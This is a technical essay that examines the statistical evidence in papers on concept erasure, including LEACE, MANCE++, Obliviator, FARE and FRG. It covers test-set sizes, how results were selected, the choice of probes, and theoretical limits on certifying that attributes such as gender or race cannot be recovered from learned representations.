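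This affects the comparison with Obliviator even for safety, where the majority share is only 51.0%. For two Llama models, Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen model, the probe scored 0.7 or 0.8 points below that share after erasure with Obliviator. These four results do not count as chance-level, although random guessing would average about a full point below the majority share.

When profession accuracy could fall by at most five points, MANCE++ had a valid gender result for 12 of the 13 models. All 12 results were within 0.1 points of the majority share after rounding, a difference of at most a few answers. Ordinary sampling error would scatter independent scores far more widely. The probes may have given every biography the same answer, but the tables include neither AUCs nor answer counts to check this. The way the results were selected could also explain why they are so close to the majority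 share.

### Sixty rounds to choose from

For every iterative method, Avitan and colleagues tested the representations after each round of erasure. They state clearly that they reported the round with the test score closest to chance, among those that kept the loss of other information within a fixed limit.

The rule makes it much easier to meet the half-point criterion. If the true accuracy stayed at 52% and the scores were independent, the probability that at least one round would meet the criterion would be 50% with ten rounds and 98% with 60. Real scores are not independent, because the rounds share test examples and differ only gradually, so the actual effect is smaller. But the rule still favours methods with many rounds over a one-step method such as LEACE, which has only one chance to meet the criterion.

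Noise also affects the budget, which limits how much accuracy may fall on a control task, such as predicting profession when the concept is gender. The strictest budget is one point. After LEACE, profession accuracy with Gemma-3-12B rose by 3.5 points, and accuracy on the control task for safety rose by 3.8. LEACE cannot add information about either task, though it may make the existing information easier to learn. Changes of this size suggest that retraining a probe can shift accuracy by more than one point, so some erasers may have met or missed the strictest budget by chance.

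Choosing the round on the 2,400 validation examples would remove the bias. A larger test set would also help, and the standard test split of *Bias in Bios* is about 40 times as large as the one used. MANCE took about eight minutes for one gender setting on a single graphics processor. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, using the full test split would add roughly an hour per model.

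### Training the eraser and the probe on the same biographies

The probe in these experiments is trained on the same 7,200 examples used to fit the eraser. MANCE++ begins with LEACE, which makes the class means equal on those examples, so the probe can't learn to use a difference in means even if one reappears in new data.

That difference could be substantial. The study's smallest language model has 896-dimensional representations. If they encode gender strongly, the formula for LEACE's leftover predicts that the best possible linear classifier would reach about 64% accuracy on new biographies. A linear probe trained on 7,200 fresh biographies would reach about 60%. The later steps of MANCE++ may remove part of this leftover, but how much cannot be determined from the published scores. Measuring it would require a second labelled sample to train the probe, and *Bias in Bios* has more than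 enough biographies for that.

Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores come from a fixed kind of probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. The shared training sample makes this limitation matter more, because it restricts what even that kind of probe can find.

### Three hundred photographs

Each CelebA setting has 1,200 training, 300 validation and 300 test images, although the collection contains more than 200,000 photographs. One test image changes accuracy by a third of a percentage point, so "at chance" means that the number of correct answers is within one of the number of test images in the majority class. A probe that guesses at random on a balanced attribute would land in that range only 14% of the time.

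MANCE++ achieved it for all 40 attributes when the budget was five points and the controls were the attributes least correlated with the erased one. The score equaled the majority share for 36 attributes and differed from it by one image for the other four. As with gender in the biographies, constant answers and the choice of round are likely explanations.

The scores are least informative for rare attributes. If fewer than 5% of people have an attribute, a representative test set of 300 people contains fewer than 15 positives. With 15 positives, the minimum detectable advantage is 16 points in balanced accuracy and 0.19 in AUC. A measured AUC of exactly 0.5 would still be compatible with a true AUC of about 0.63.

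Plain accuracy is even less informative here. For baldness, blurriness, double chins, moustaches, narrow eyes and pale skin, every method that stayed within a three-point budget had accuracy exactly equal to the majority share. This includes LEACE, which does not target nonlinear information. A probe that always predicts "no" would produce the same result with any eraser, so accuracy on these six attributes cannot help rank the methods.

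Other attributes do provide evidence. After LEACE, the probe's accuracy at predicting whether the person was male was 37.3 points above the majority share. After MANCE++ with the least correlated controls, it was no higher than the majority share, a drop of more than 30 points even after allowing almost five points for sampling error. With the most correlated controls, such as lipstick and heavy makeup, MANCE++ could not remove the information within a five-point budget, and the advantage stayed at 37.3 points.

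### The highest score from ten probes

The Obliviator paper uses a stricter test. It trains three neural networks and seven support vector machines with different settings, then reports the highest accuracy of the ten. These support vector machines can draw curved boundaries between classes. Erasure continues until the highest accuracy is close to the majority share.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* gives a good reason for using both neural networks and support vector machines as probes. In one experiment, after erasure by a simpler method with a single large encoder, the neural networks scored at chance while a support vector machine still scored about 80%. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, they also scored about 80%, so the concept was still present after erasure and the networks had failed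 to learn it.

For ten independent probes at chance, taking the highest score would bias the result upward by about 0.24 points on the standard biography test set and 1.6 points on a set of 2,400 examples, so this precaution adds little bias when the test set is large.

The paper gives its datasets' class shares and refers to earlier papers for the biography splits. Its main claims concern large differences. After erasure with the best competing methods, accuracy at predicting the concept was still 12 to 14 points above the majority share on the three datasets when the representations came from a language model fine-tuned on the main task, and 8 to 12 points above it when the representations were unmodified. About 240 test examples are enough to detect an eight-point advantage, so the exact size of the test sets matters little for this comparison.

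Test set size matters more for the claim that Obliviator achieves full erasure. If the biography test set is about as large as the standard one, and the highest probe score exactly equals the majority share, then every probe's advantage would be below about 0.3 points. But the results are plotted as curves that end near that share, so a precise bound is difficult to calculate.

Obliviator looks much weaker in the experiments by Avitan and colleagues, where it did not reduce gender accuracy to chance for any of the 13 models when profession accuracy was allowed to fall by at most one or five points. This does not contradict the earlier result. On BERT representations, Simai and colleagues found that Obliviator's profession accuracy was only 56% to 61% once gender accuracy had fallen to about 56%. The original representations allow about 80%, so a five-point limit excludes the rounds in which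 Obliviator removes the most gender information. Obliviator also had far fewer biographies to learn from in the experiments by Avitan and colleagues.

### Gaps of 0.6 to 3.1 points

Simai and colleagues trained every eraser with five random seeds. For each, they trained the neural-network probe three times and kept the highest accuracy, to test the eraser against the strongest probe. They then reported the seed with the best overall trade-off, which they measured by subtracting gender accuracy from profession accuracy and summing the differences along the curve.

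These choices bias the gender score in opposite directions. On 99,335 biographies, sampling error makes the highest of three independent scores 0.13 points too high on average, and the lowest of five 0.18 points too low. These errors are small, but different seeds can also produce erasers that actually differ in quality, so a typical attempt may do worse than the reported best of five.

Simai and colleagues say they follow Obliviator's protocol, but the Obliviator paper says it reports the lowest trade-off curve from its independent runs, which is the opposite choice. Its main text mentions five runs and its appendix mentions three. Simai and colleagues treat all methods the same way, but their curves are not directly comparable with the older ones.

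As a robustness check, Simai and colleagues tested the erased biographies with three other kinds of probe. Gender accuracy was 54.3% with a support vector machine, 55.6% with a four-layer neural network and 56.8% with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each biography the label of the most similar training examples. They report that these scores are 0.6 to 3.1 points from the majority baseline.

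On a test set of 2,400 examples, the smallest gap would be indistinguishable from noise. On the standard test set, the standard error is only 0.16 points, so the gaps are about 4, 12 and 20 standard errors, which shows that gender is still predictable. The same data also rule out, at the 95% level, a plain accuracy more than 3.4 points above the majority share for any of these three probes.

The leftover would be larger if measured in balanced accuracy. With normally distributed scores and the best threshold, gaps of 0.6, 1.9 and 3.1 points would correspond to balanced accuracies of about 53%, 55% and 56%, or three to six points above chance.

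The choice of probe made more difference than sampling error. In a separate analysis at the standard settings, the paper's main probe, a five-layer network, reached 54.7%, two percentage points less than the nearest-neighbour classifier. The five-layer network had been the strongest probe in the researchers' own search. A larger test set would measure this gap more precisely, but the researchers would still have to try nearest neighbours to find it.

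### An independence test on tweets

For the two sets of tweets, Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether the erased code was independent of race. They calculated HSIC on held-out data and compared it with the values from 500 random shuffles of the race labels. They ran this test at the 5% significance level on 20 separate subsamples of each size.

| Tweets per subsample | Rejections, DIAL-Mention | Rejections, DIAL-Sentiment |
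|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With the original BERT representations, all the tests rejected independence, even with 1,000 tweets. The erased code clearly depends on race much less, but it still depends on it. If it were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject independence, and ten or more rejections would be almost impossible. With only 1,000 tweets, all 20 tests of the erased code were non-significant, so a test set of that size would not have revealed the remaining dependence.

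Simai and colleagues conclude that the remaining dependence takes thousands of samples to detect. That is true of the HSIC test they used, but the number needed depends as much on the test as on the dependence. On DIAL-Mention, the nearest-neighbour probe was right 57.3% of the time, and detecting an advantage that large takes only about 300 test examples. The probe had already been trained, whereas the HSIC test checks for every kind of dependence at once, without training.

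The twenty separate subsamples of 5,000 require 100,000 held-out tweets. If the probes were scored on that many, their standard error would be about 0.16 points, and even the one-point gap on DIAL-Sentiment would be much larger than sampling error. The paper does not say whether the probes used the same tweets.

### Which comparisons hold up

The evidence for large reductions is strong. In the example with Llama-3.2-3B, the difference between LEACE and MANCE++ is 35 points, more than 30 times the standard error of either score. Neither sampling error nor the choice of round can explain it. Avitan and colleagues also ran MANCE++ without restricting the directions of movement. At a five-point budget, this version left an average advantage of about ten points, compared with zero for the full method. It stayed within the budget in only 32 settings, compared with 38 for the full method, so the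 two averages cover slightly different settings, but the ten-point difference is too large to be sampling error.

The autoencoder's advantage in preserving other information is also convincing. At about 56% gender accuracy, it kept about 74% profession accuracy, 13 to 18 points more than the two versions of Obliviator. Small mismatches in gender accuracy hardly affect this comparison, because profession accuracy changed by about 0.7 points for each point of gender accuracy when Simai and colleagues varied the length of training. The comparison on LLaMA representations is at about 63% gender accuracy, more than nine points above the majority share, so it concerns partial erasure.

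Close rankings are less certain. For Llama-3.2-3B, IGBP scored 2.1 points above the majority share and MANCE++ scored 0.0 points above it. If the two probes' errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Both scores were also the best of many rounds.

Averaging over settings reduces sampling error less than it would if the scores were independent. At a five-point budget, MANCE+, which applies LEACE but skips the step that removes differences in variance, had an average advantage of 0.7 points, compared with 0.0 for MANCE++. At a one-point budget, MANCE++ had the larger advantage, at 1.6 points compared with 1.4 for MANCE+. An average over all 39 settings has a standard error of about 0.16 points if every score is independent. But the gender majority share is the same for all 13 models, which suggests that they were tested on the same biographies. If errors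 are correlated across models tested on the same concept, the standard error could be as high as 0.6 points.

Averages also depend on which settings they include. In one table by Avitan and colleagues, Obliviator has an average advantage of 0.0 points across the 13 settings in which it stayed within the strictest budget. In another, all 39 settings count as within that budget, and the average is 4.3 points. Obliviator is therefore the best method on this measure in one table and a middling one in the other, and the difference is not due to sampling.

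Even the largest test sets can't show that one eraser is better than another by one point if the erasers vary between training runs. Simai and colleagues compared two ways of calculating HSIC during training and found that profession accuracy minus gender accuracy differed by up to 1.9 points, with no consistent winner. They reasonably treated the two as equivalent. By the same standard, a one-point lead over another eraser would need support from several independent runs. Their paper gives standard deviations for running times but not for probe accuracy.

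## Can any sample bound every possible probe?

No sample can bound the accuracy of every possible probe without assumptions about the representations or the probes. A test set gives bounds for the probes scored on it, but an untested probe may predict the concept better from the same vectors. A sample can bound all probes at once if the representations take few values or contain random noise, or if the best probe is known to be smooth. Bounding a limited family, such as all linear probes, requires no such assumption, but the sample needed grows with the number of dimensions.

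### A trillion cells

The signs of 40 coordinates, for example, divide the space of representations into about 10¹² cells. Suppose the representations are spread evenly over these cells, and a coin toss permanently fixed each cell's gender label. A table listing every cell's label then predicts gender with 100% accuracy.

A researcher without the table draws 100,000 examples. These form about 5 billion pairs, and each pair falls into the same cell with probability 10⁻¹², so the expected number of pairs that share a cell is 0.005. In at least 99.5% of samples, no two examples share a cell. Every label is then a separate coin toss, exactly as if the eraser had removed gender completely.

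No analysis of the sample can avoid this. Suppose a procedure returns "erased" for 80% of samples from a representation where gender is perfectly erased. Averaged over all possible tables, samples from the trillion cells differ from those samples only in the 0.5% of cases where two examples share a cell. The procedure therefore returns "erased" at least 79.5% of the time on average, and at least that often for at least one table.

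Confidence bounds have the same problem. If a 95% upper bound on the best possible accuracy is valid for every distribution, it must equal 100% in at least 95% of samples from the trillion cells. It must then also equal 100% in at least 94.5% of samples from a perfectly erased representation, which makes it useless.

With more data, a researcher could detect this leftover. Among 3.2 million examples, about five pairs share a cell. The two labels agree in every pair, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times. But the signs of 768 coordinates define about 10²³¹ cells, so no dataset will ever contain two examples in the same cell.

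An attacker who has to learn the table from examples can do no better than the researcher. The risk comes from simple rules that ordinary probes don't find. For instance, gender might depend on whether the number of positive coordinates in some fixed set is odd or even. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, any group of coordinates that leaves out a member of the set carries no information about gender, so standard probes tend to stay at chance. But someone who suspects such a rule can use linear algebra to recover the set from slightly more than 768 examples.

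### Limits on estimating the best possible error

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible rule. In *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved that no estimate of it has a guaranteed rate of convergence without conditions on the distribution. This holds even when the representations are whole numbers, which amounts to having an unlimited number of cells. An estimate may eventually approach the right value, but nobody can say in advance how many examples that will take.

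Trained classifiers have the same limitation. According to the chapter *Slow Rates of Convergence* by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), no classification rule approaches the Bayes error at a specified rate for all distributions. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) consider families of rules that can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. With such a family, for any training method and sample size, there is a distribution on which the best rule makes no errors but the trained classifier's expected error exceeds a fixed constant.

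Estimating the distributions of the two classes and comparing them doesn't help either. The best balanced accuracy is 0.5 plus half the total variation distance between those distributions, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two. Devroye and Gyorfi (2002) present a theorem that, for every estimation method, there is a distribution whose estimate always stays more than 1/4 away from it in total variation distance.

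### Certificates for representations with few values

The collision argument fails if there are few cells and many examples in each. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) uses this to certify representations of personal data. Its encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by yes-or-no questions about their attributes. Everyone in the same leaf gets the same representation, so a tree with k leaves has only k possible representations.

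The certificate limits the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people a classifier labels "yes". For a probe that predicts the group, the gap is twice the amount by which its balanced accuracy exceeds 50%. A certified limit of 0.04 therefore means that no classifier can predict the group with a balanced accuracy above 52%.

Within a leaf, even the best probe can do no better than name the group that is more common there relative to its overall size. The best balanced accuracy is the average, over people, of

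max(q₀/(2π₀), q₁/(2π₁)),

where q₀ and q₁ are the shares of the two groups in a person's leaf and π₀ and π₁ are their shares in the whole population. The procedure bounds this average in four steps, with a total error probability of 5%:

1. Compute Clopper–Pearson bounds on the two population shares from the training data. This step uses 0.5% of the error probability.
2. Compute such bounds on the group shares in every leaf from validation data that played no part in building the tree. The k leaves divide 4% between them. Together with the first step, this gives an upper limit t for the expression above in each leaf.
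3. Average the limits t over the people in a separate test set and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, using the last 0.5%. This allows for uncertainty about how common each leaf is.
4. Double the result and subtract 1 to get the certified gap.

The cost comes mainly from the second step. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the leaves are equally common and the erasure is perfect. With n validation examples, each leaf has n/k of them, so the standard error of a group share is ½√(k/n). The limit t exceeds 0.5 by z of these standard errors, where z allows for k leaves and two directions, plus about 0.8 more because the larger of two noisy shares is above one half on average. Setting the total equal to ε gives

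n = k(z + 0.8)²/(4ε²).

A limit of 51% requires about 340,000 examples with 10 leaves, 4.7 million with 100 and 60 million with 1,000. The requirement grows slightly faster than k because splitting the error probability among more leaves also raises z.

Jovanović and colleagues used two datasets of income records from the US census, with sex as the attribute to hide, and one of health records, with age above or below 60. The Californian census data have 165,546 training and 18,395 test examples, the national data 1,429,070 and 158,786, and the health data 174,732 and 43,683. The certificates were tighter on the national data than on the Californian data. The next table comes from an experiment that varied the maximum number of leaves, with settings that strongly favour fairness:

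| Maximum number of leaves | Accuracy on the main task | Measured gap | Certified gap | Limit on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 51.4% |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 52.1% |
| 20 | 77.4% | 0.008 | 0.072 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 54.1% |

With settings that favour accuracy on the main task, the certified gap rose from 0.138 with three leaves to 0.303 with 50. On the health data, a representation with a measured gap of 0.262 had a certified gap of 0.391. The researchers trained 24 other classifiers on it, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the certified value.

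The measured gap usually comes from a classifier trained for another task, so its distance from the certificate does not measure how loose the certificate is. In one medical prediction task, the certified gap was 0.57, while the classifier's gap was at most 0.05. A classifier trained to predict age from the same representation might have a gap much closer to 0.57. The 95% confidence applies to a single representation chosen in advance, but the plots show the best certificates from many settings.

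Limiting the number of values does not alone remove a concept. When the researchers replaced the tree with ordinary clustering, which ignores the attribute, both the gaps and the certificates were much worse. The method also can't certify LEACE's output directly, because those vectors take practically unlimited values. A researcher could publish only the cluster each vector belongs to and certify the clusters, but that certificate would not bound how well someone with access to the vectors could predict the concept.

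### Adding noise

A representation can take unlimited values and still allow a bound if each vector contains enough random noise. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) starts from a general form of the collision argument. With K equally likely cells and n training examples, there is always a table for which a trained classifier's gap falls short of the best possible gap by at least about (1 − 1/K)ⁿ on average. For a trillion cells and 100,000 examples, the shortfall is at least about 0.9999999 out of 1.

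Adding normally distributed noise to every coordinate blurs the boundaries between cells, so that each example also provides information about its neighbours. Let r be the length of the longest representation divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Gitiaux and Rangwala analyse a simple probe that estimates how densely each class occupies the space and names the denser one. For equal classes, their theorem implies that this probe's balanced accuracy is within ε of the best possible, on average, with

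n = 8 exp(r²)/ε²

training examples. To get within one percentage point, this is about 217,000 examples for r = 1 and 650 million for r = 3. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it affects r. A whitened vector with 768 coordinates has a typical length of about 28, so even r = 3 takes noise with more than nine times the standard deviation of the coordinates themselves. Noise that strong would destroy most of the other information too.

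The formula gives a sufficient amount of noise, but in small experiments much less was enough to help. Gitiaux and Rangwala used a synthetic dataset of points on two rolled-up surfaces, one for each group. They first trained an encoder without noise against an adversary, a network trained to predict the group while the encoder learns to prevent it. The adversary ended with a gap of 0.05, but a new network trained on the finished representation reached 0.79, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of almost 90%. With noise, the corresponding gaps were 0.08 and 0.13, but the error in reconstructing the original data rose from 0.09 to 1.19. On images of simple shapes, noise reduced the difference between the two gaps from 0.52 to 0.06 without increasing the reconstruction error.

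### Assuming that the adversary is optimal

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes an assumption about the adversary instead of restricting the representation. The user of its method, FRG, chooses a maximum gap and an error probability δ, and FRG either returns a representation or reports that it found no solution. FRG guarantees that the probability of returning a representation with a larger gap, for any classifier, is at most δ.

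FRG uses 90% of its data to learn a representation and train an adversary to predict the group from it. It then pairs people from the two groups in the other 10% and takes the difference between the adversary's predictions for each pair. A t-test gives a confidence interval for the average difference, and FRG returns the representation if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the permitted gap. It never tries a second candidate after a failure, because repeated testing would invalidate δ.

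The proof assumes independent examples, a sample large enough for the t-test and, most importantly, an adversary that achieves the largest possible gap. In practice, the adversary is a separately trained network that may not achieve that gap, in which case the t-test bounds only the gap of that network. For the representation with a trillion cells, such a network would score at chance, so FRG could return a representation from which gender is perfectly predictable.

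The experiments covered about 41,000 census records, 55,000 health records and 195,000 Californian income records. Luo and colleagues ran each method 20 times per setting with δ = 0.1. FRG returned a representation in at least 90% of runs and exceeded the permitted gap in no more than 10%, while most of the six competing methods exceeded it more often. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% limit, because even with no violations the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 14%. The researchers also measured the gaps using classifiers they trained, so another classifier could have shown a larger gap.

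FARE also stayed within the permitted gaps, but its certificates were often several times larger than the gaps FRG was set to guarantee. FRG also tended to predict the main task better. FRG's smaller guaranteed gaps depend on the assumption about the adversary, which FARE does not need.

Another concern is the size of the final test, which for the smaller census dataset contains about 2,460 people, roughly 820 of them from the less common gender. If each of those 820 appears in one pair and the adversary's predictions vary as much as coin flips, the margin of error is 0.041. That exceeds the smallest permitted gap of 0.04, so FRG could not pass even with a measured gap of zero. FRG usually passed, so the adversary's predictions probably varied less than coin flips. The adversary may have classified almost everyone as a man, as probes trained for plain accuracy tend to do when the classes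 are unequal in size. Training it for balanced accuracy would make the test more demanding.

To avoid the assumption, Luo and colleagues also built a variant that limits mutual information, a measure of how much the representation reveals about the group. They tested it on the census records with a permitted gap of 0.2, using between 10% and 100% of the training data. The variant exceeded the permitted gap in fewer than 10% of runs at every size. An autoencoder with no fairness constraint exceeded it more often than that when trained on less than 65% of the data.

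However, the variant was far too strict. It kept the gap near zero but predicted income poorly, even with all the data. The quantity it can compute limits all the information the representation contains about a person, including information unrelated to gender. Luo and colleagues therefore consider the variant impractical.

### When a failed attack rules out better ones

Diaz and colleagues found conditions under which the failure of one small network rules out success by any other adversary. Suppose a network of the chosen size can closely approximate the best possible rule. On a large training sample, the best rule's loss is close to its true loss, so the lowest training loss the network can reach is at most slightly higher than that true loss. If the lowest training loss is still close to the loss from guessing, the best rule can't do much better than guessing.

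For a network with w hidden units and n examples, the allowance for error is the sum of terms proportional to 1/√n, 1/w and 1/√w. The multipliers depend on the Barron constant, which is large for functions that change rapidly. The table for a trillion cells has an enormous Barron constant because neighbouring cells have unrelated labels. A researcher has to assume that the constant is small, since they can't use a sample to learn how rapidly the best rule changes if they can't use it to find that rule.

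Diaz and colleagues used a single coordinate, 100,000 examples and 1,000 hidden units in their experiment. The two classes had nearly normal distributions between 0.02 and 0.2 standard deviations apart, so they could calculate the Barron constant exactly. They trained more than 500 networks to get close to the lowest training loss. The guaranteed minimum loss for any adversary was 89% to 97% of that training loss.

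These percentages limit accuracy only loosely, because near chance a small change in squared loss corresponds to a large change in accuracy. If L is the guaranteed loss on a scale where guessing gives 1, accuracy is at most ½(1 + √(1 − L)). The guarantees therefore limit accuracy to about 58% for the closest classes and 67% for the furthest, while the best rules actually reach 50.4% and 54.0%.

Diaz and colleagues also have a version that doesn't require smoothness, for representations with a limited number of values. Its margin, 2√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) in squared loss, does not depend on the number of values k, but k still matters because a lookup table fits some of the noise and lowers the training loss by about k/n. With ten equally common values, 100,000 examples and perfect erasure, this version limits accuracy to 56%, while FARE's bounds on the individual leaves would limit it to about 52%.

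### All linear probes at once

The same reasoning gives a bound for any fixed family of probes. Let h be the family's most accurate probe on new data, which the researcher doesn't know. Its accuracy on a sample is unlikely to be far below its true accuracy, and the highest accuracy of any probe in the family on that sample is at least as high. So with 95% confidence,

true accuracy of the best probe ≤ highest accuracy on the sample + 1.22/√n.

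The margin is Hoeffding's margin for a single probe. Family size matters because a large family contains probes that fit the noise. If a million probes are all at chance and their scores are independent, the highest score is on average 4.9 standard errors above chance. With the normal approximation for the margin, it takes about 106,000 examples to bring the bound down to 51%.

There are infinitely many linear probes, but they can't label a large sample in every possible way. In d dimensions, they can label n points in at most about (en/(d + 1))^(d+1) of the 2ⁿ conceivable ways. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequalities rest on this limit. *Automatic Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, 1988) uses them to compare a selected classifier with the best one in its class. The results hold for any distribution and cover linear classifiers as well as several more flexible kinds.

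For d = 768 dimensions, counting patterns shows that about 48 million examples are enough to bound every linear probe at 51% after a perfect erasure. The true requirement may be lower, because many patterns are nearly identical. If the representations are normally distributed, it can't be much below 1.5 million, because the bound has to be higher than the accuracy a probe can reach on pure noise. A probe that uses the difference between the two sample means has an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.4√(d/n) on its own n training examples, even when they are pure noise. Both figures are far above the 15,500 examples needed for one finished probe.

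A better proof can't remove the dependence on dimension without further assumptions. In *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, Antos and Lugosi prove that for linear classifiers and several other families with k parameters, every learning method has some fixed problem on which its expected error exceeds a constant times k/n for infinitely many sample sizes n. Kong and Valiant's direct estimate of the best linear accuracy needs only on the order of √d examples in d dimensions, but it assumes that the classes are normally distributed.

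The bound is also hard to compute because finding the linear probe with the highest accuracy on a sample is intractable in general. If training stops at a worse probe, the computed bound may be too low. Squared loss avoids this problem because a formula gives the linear fit with the lowest loss.

Larger families of probes quickly make the bound useless. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has about 77,000 weights for a 768-dimensional input, a hundred times as many as a linear probe, and needs very roughly a hundred times as much data. Once a family can memorise the whole sample, its highest accuracy on that sample is 100%, so the bound is also 100%.
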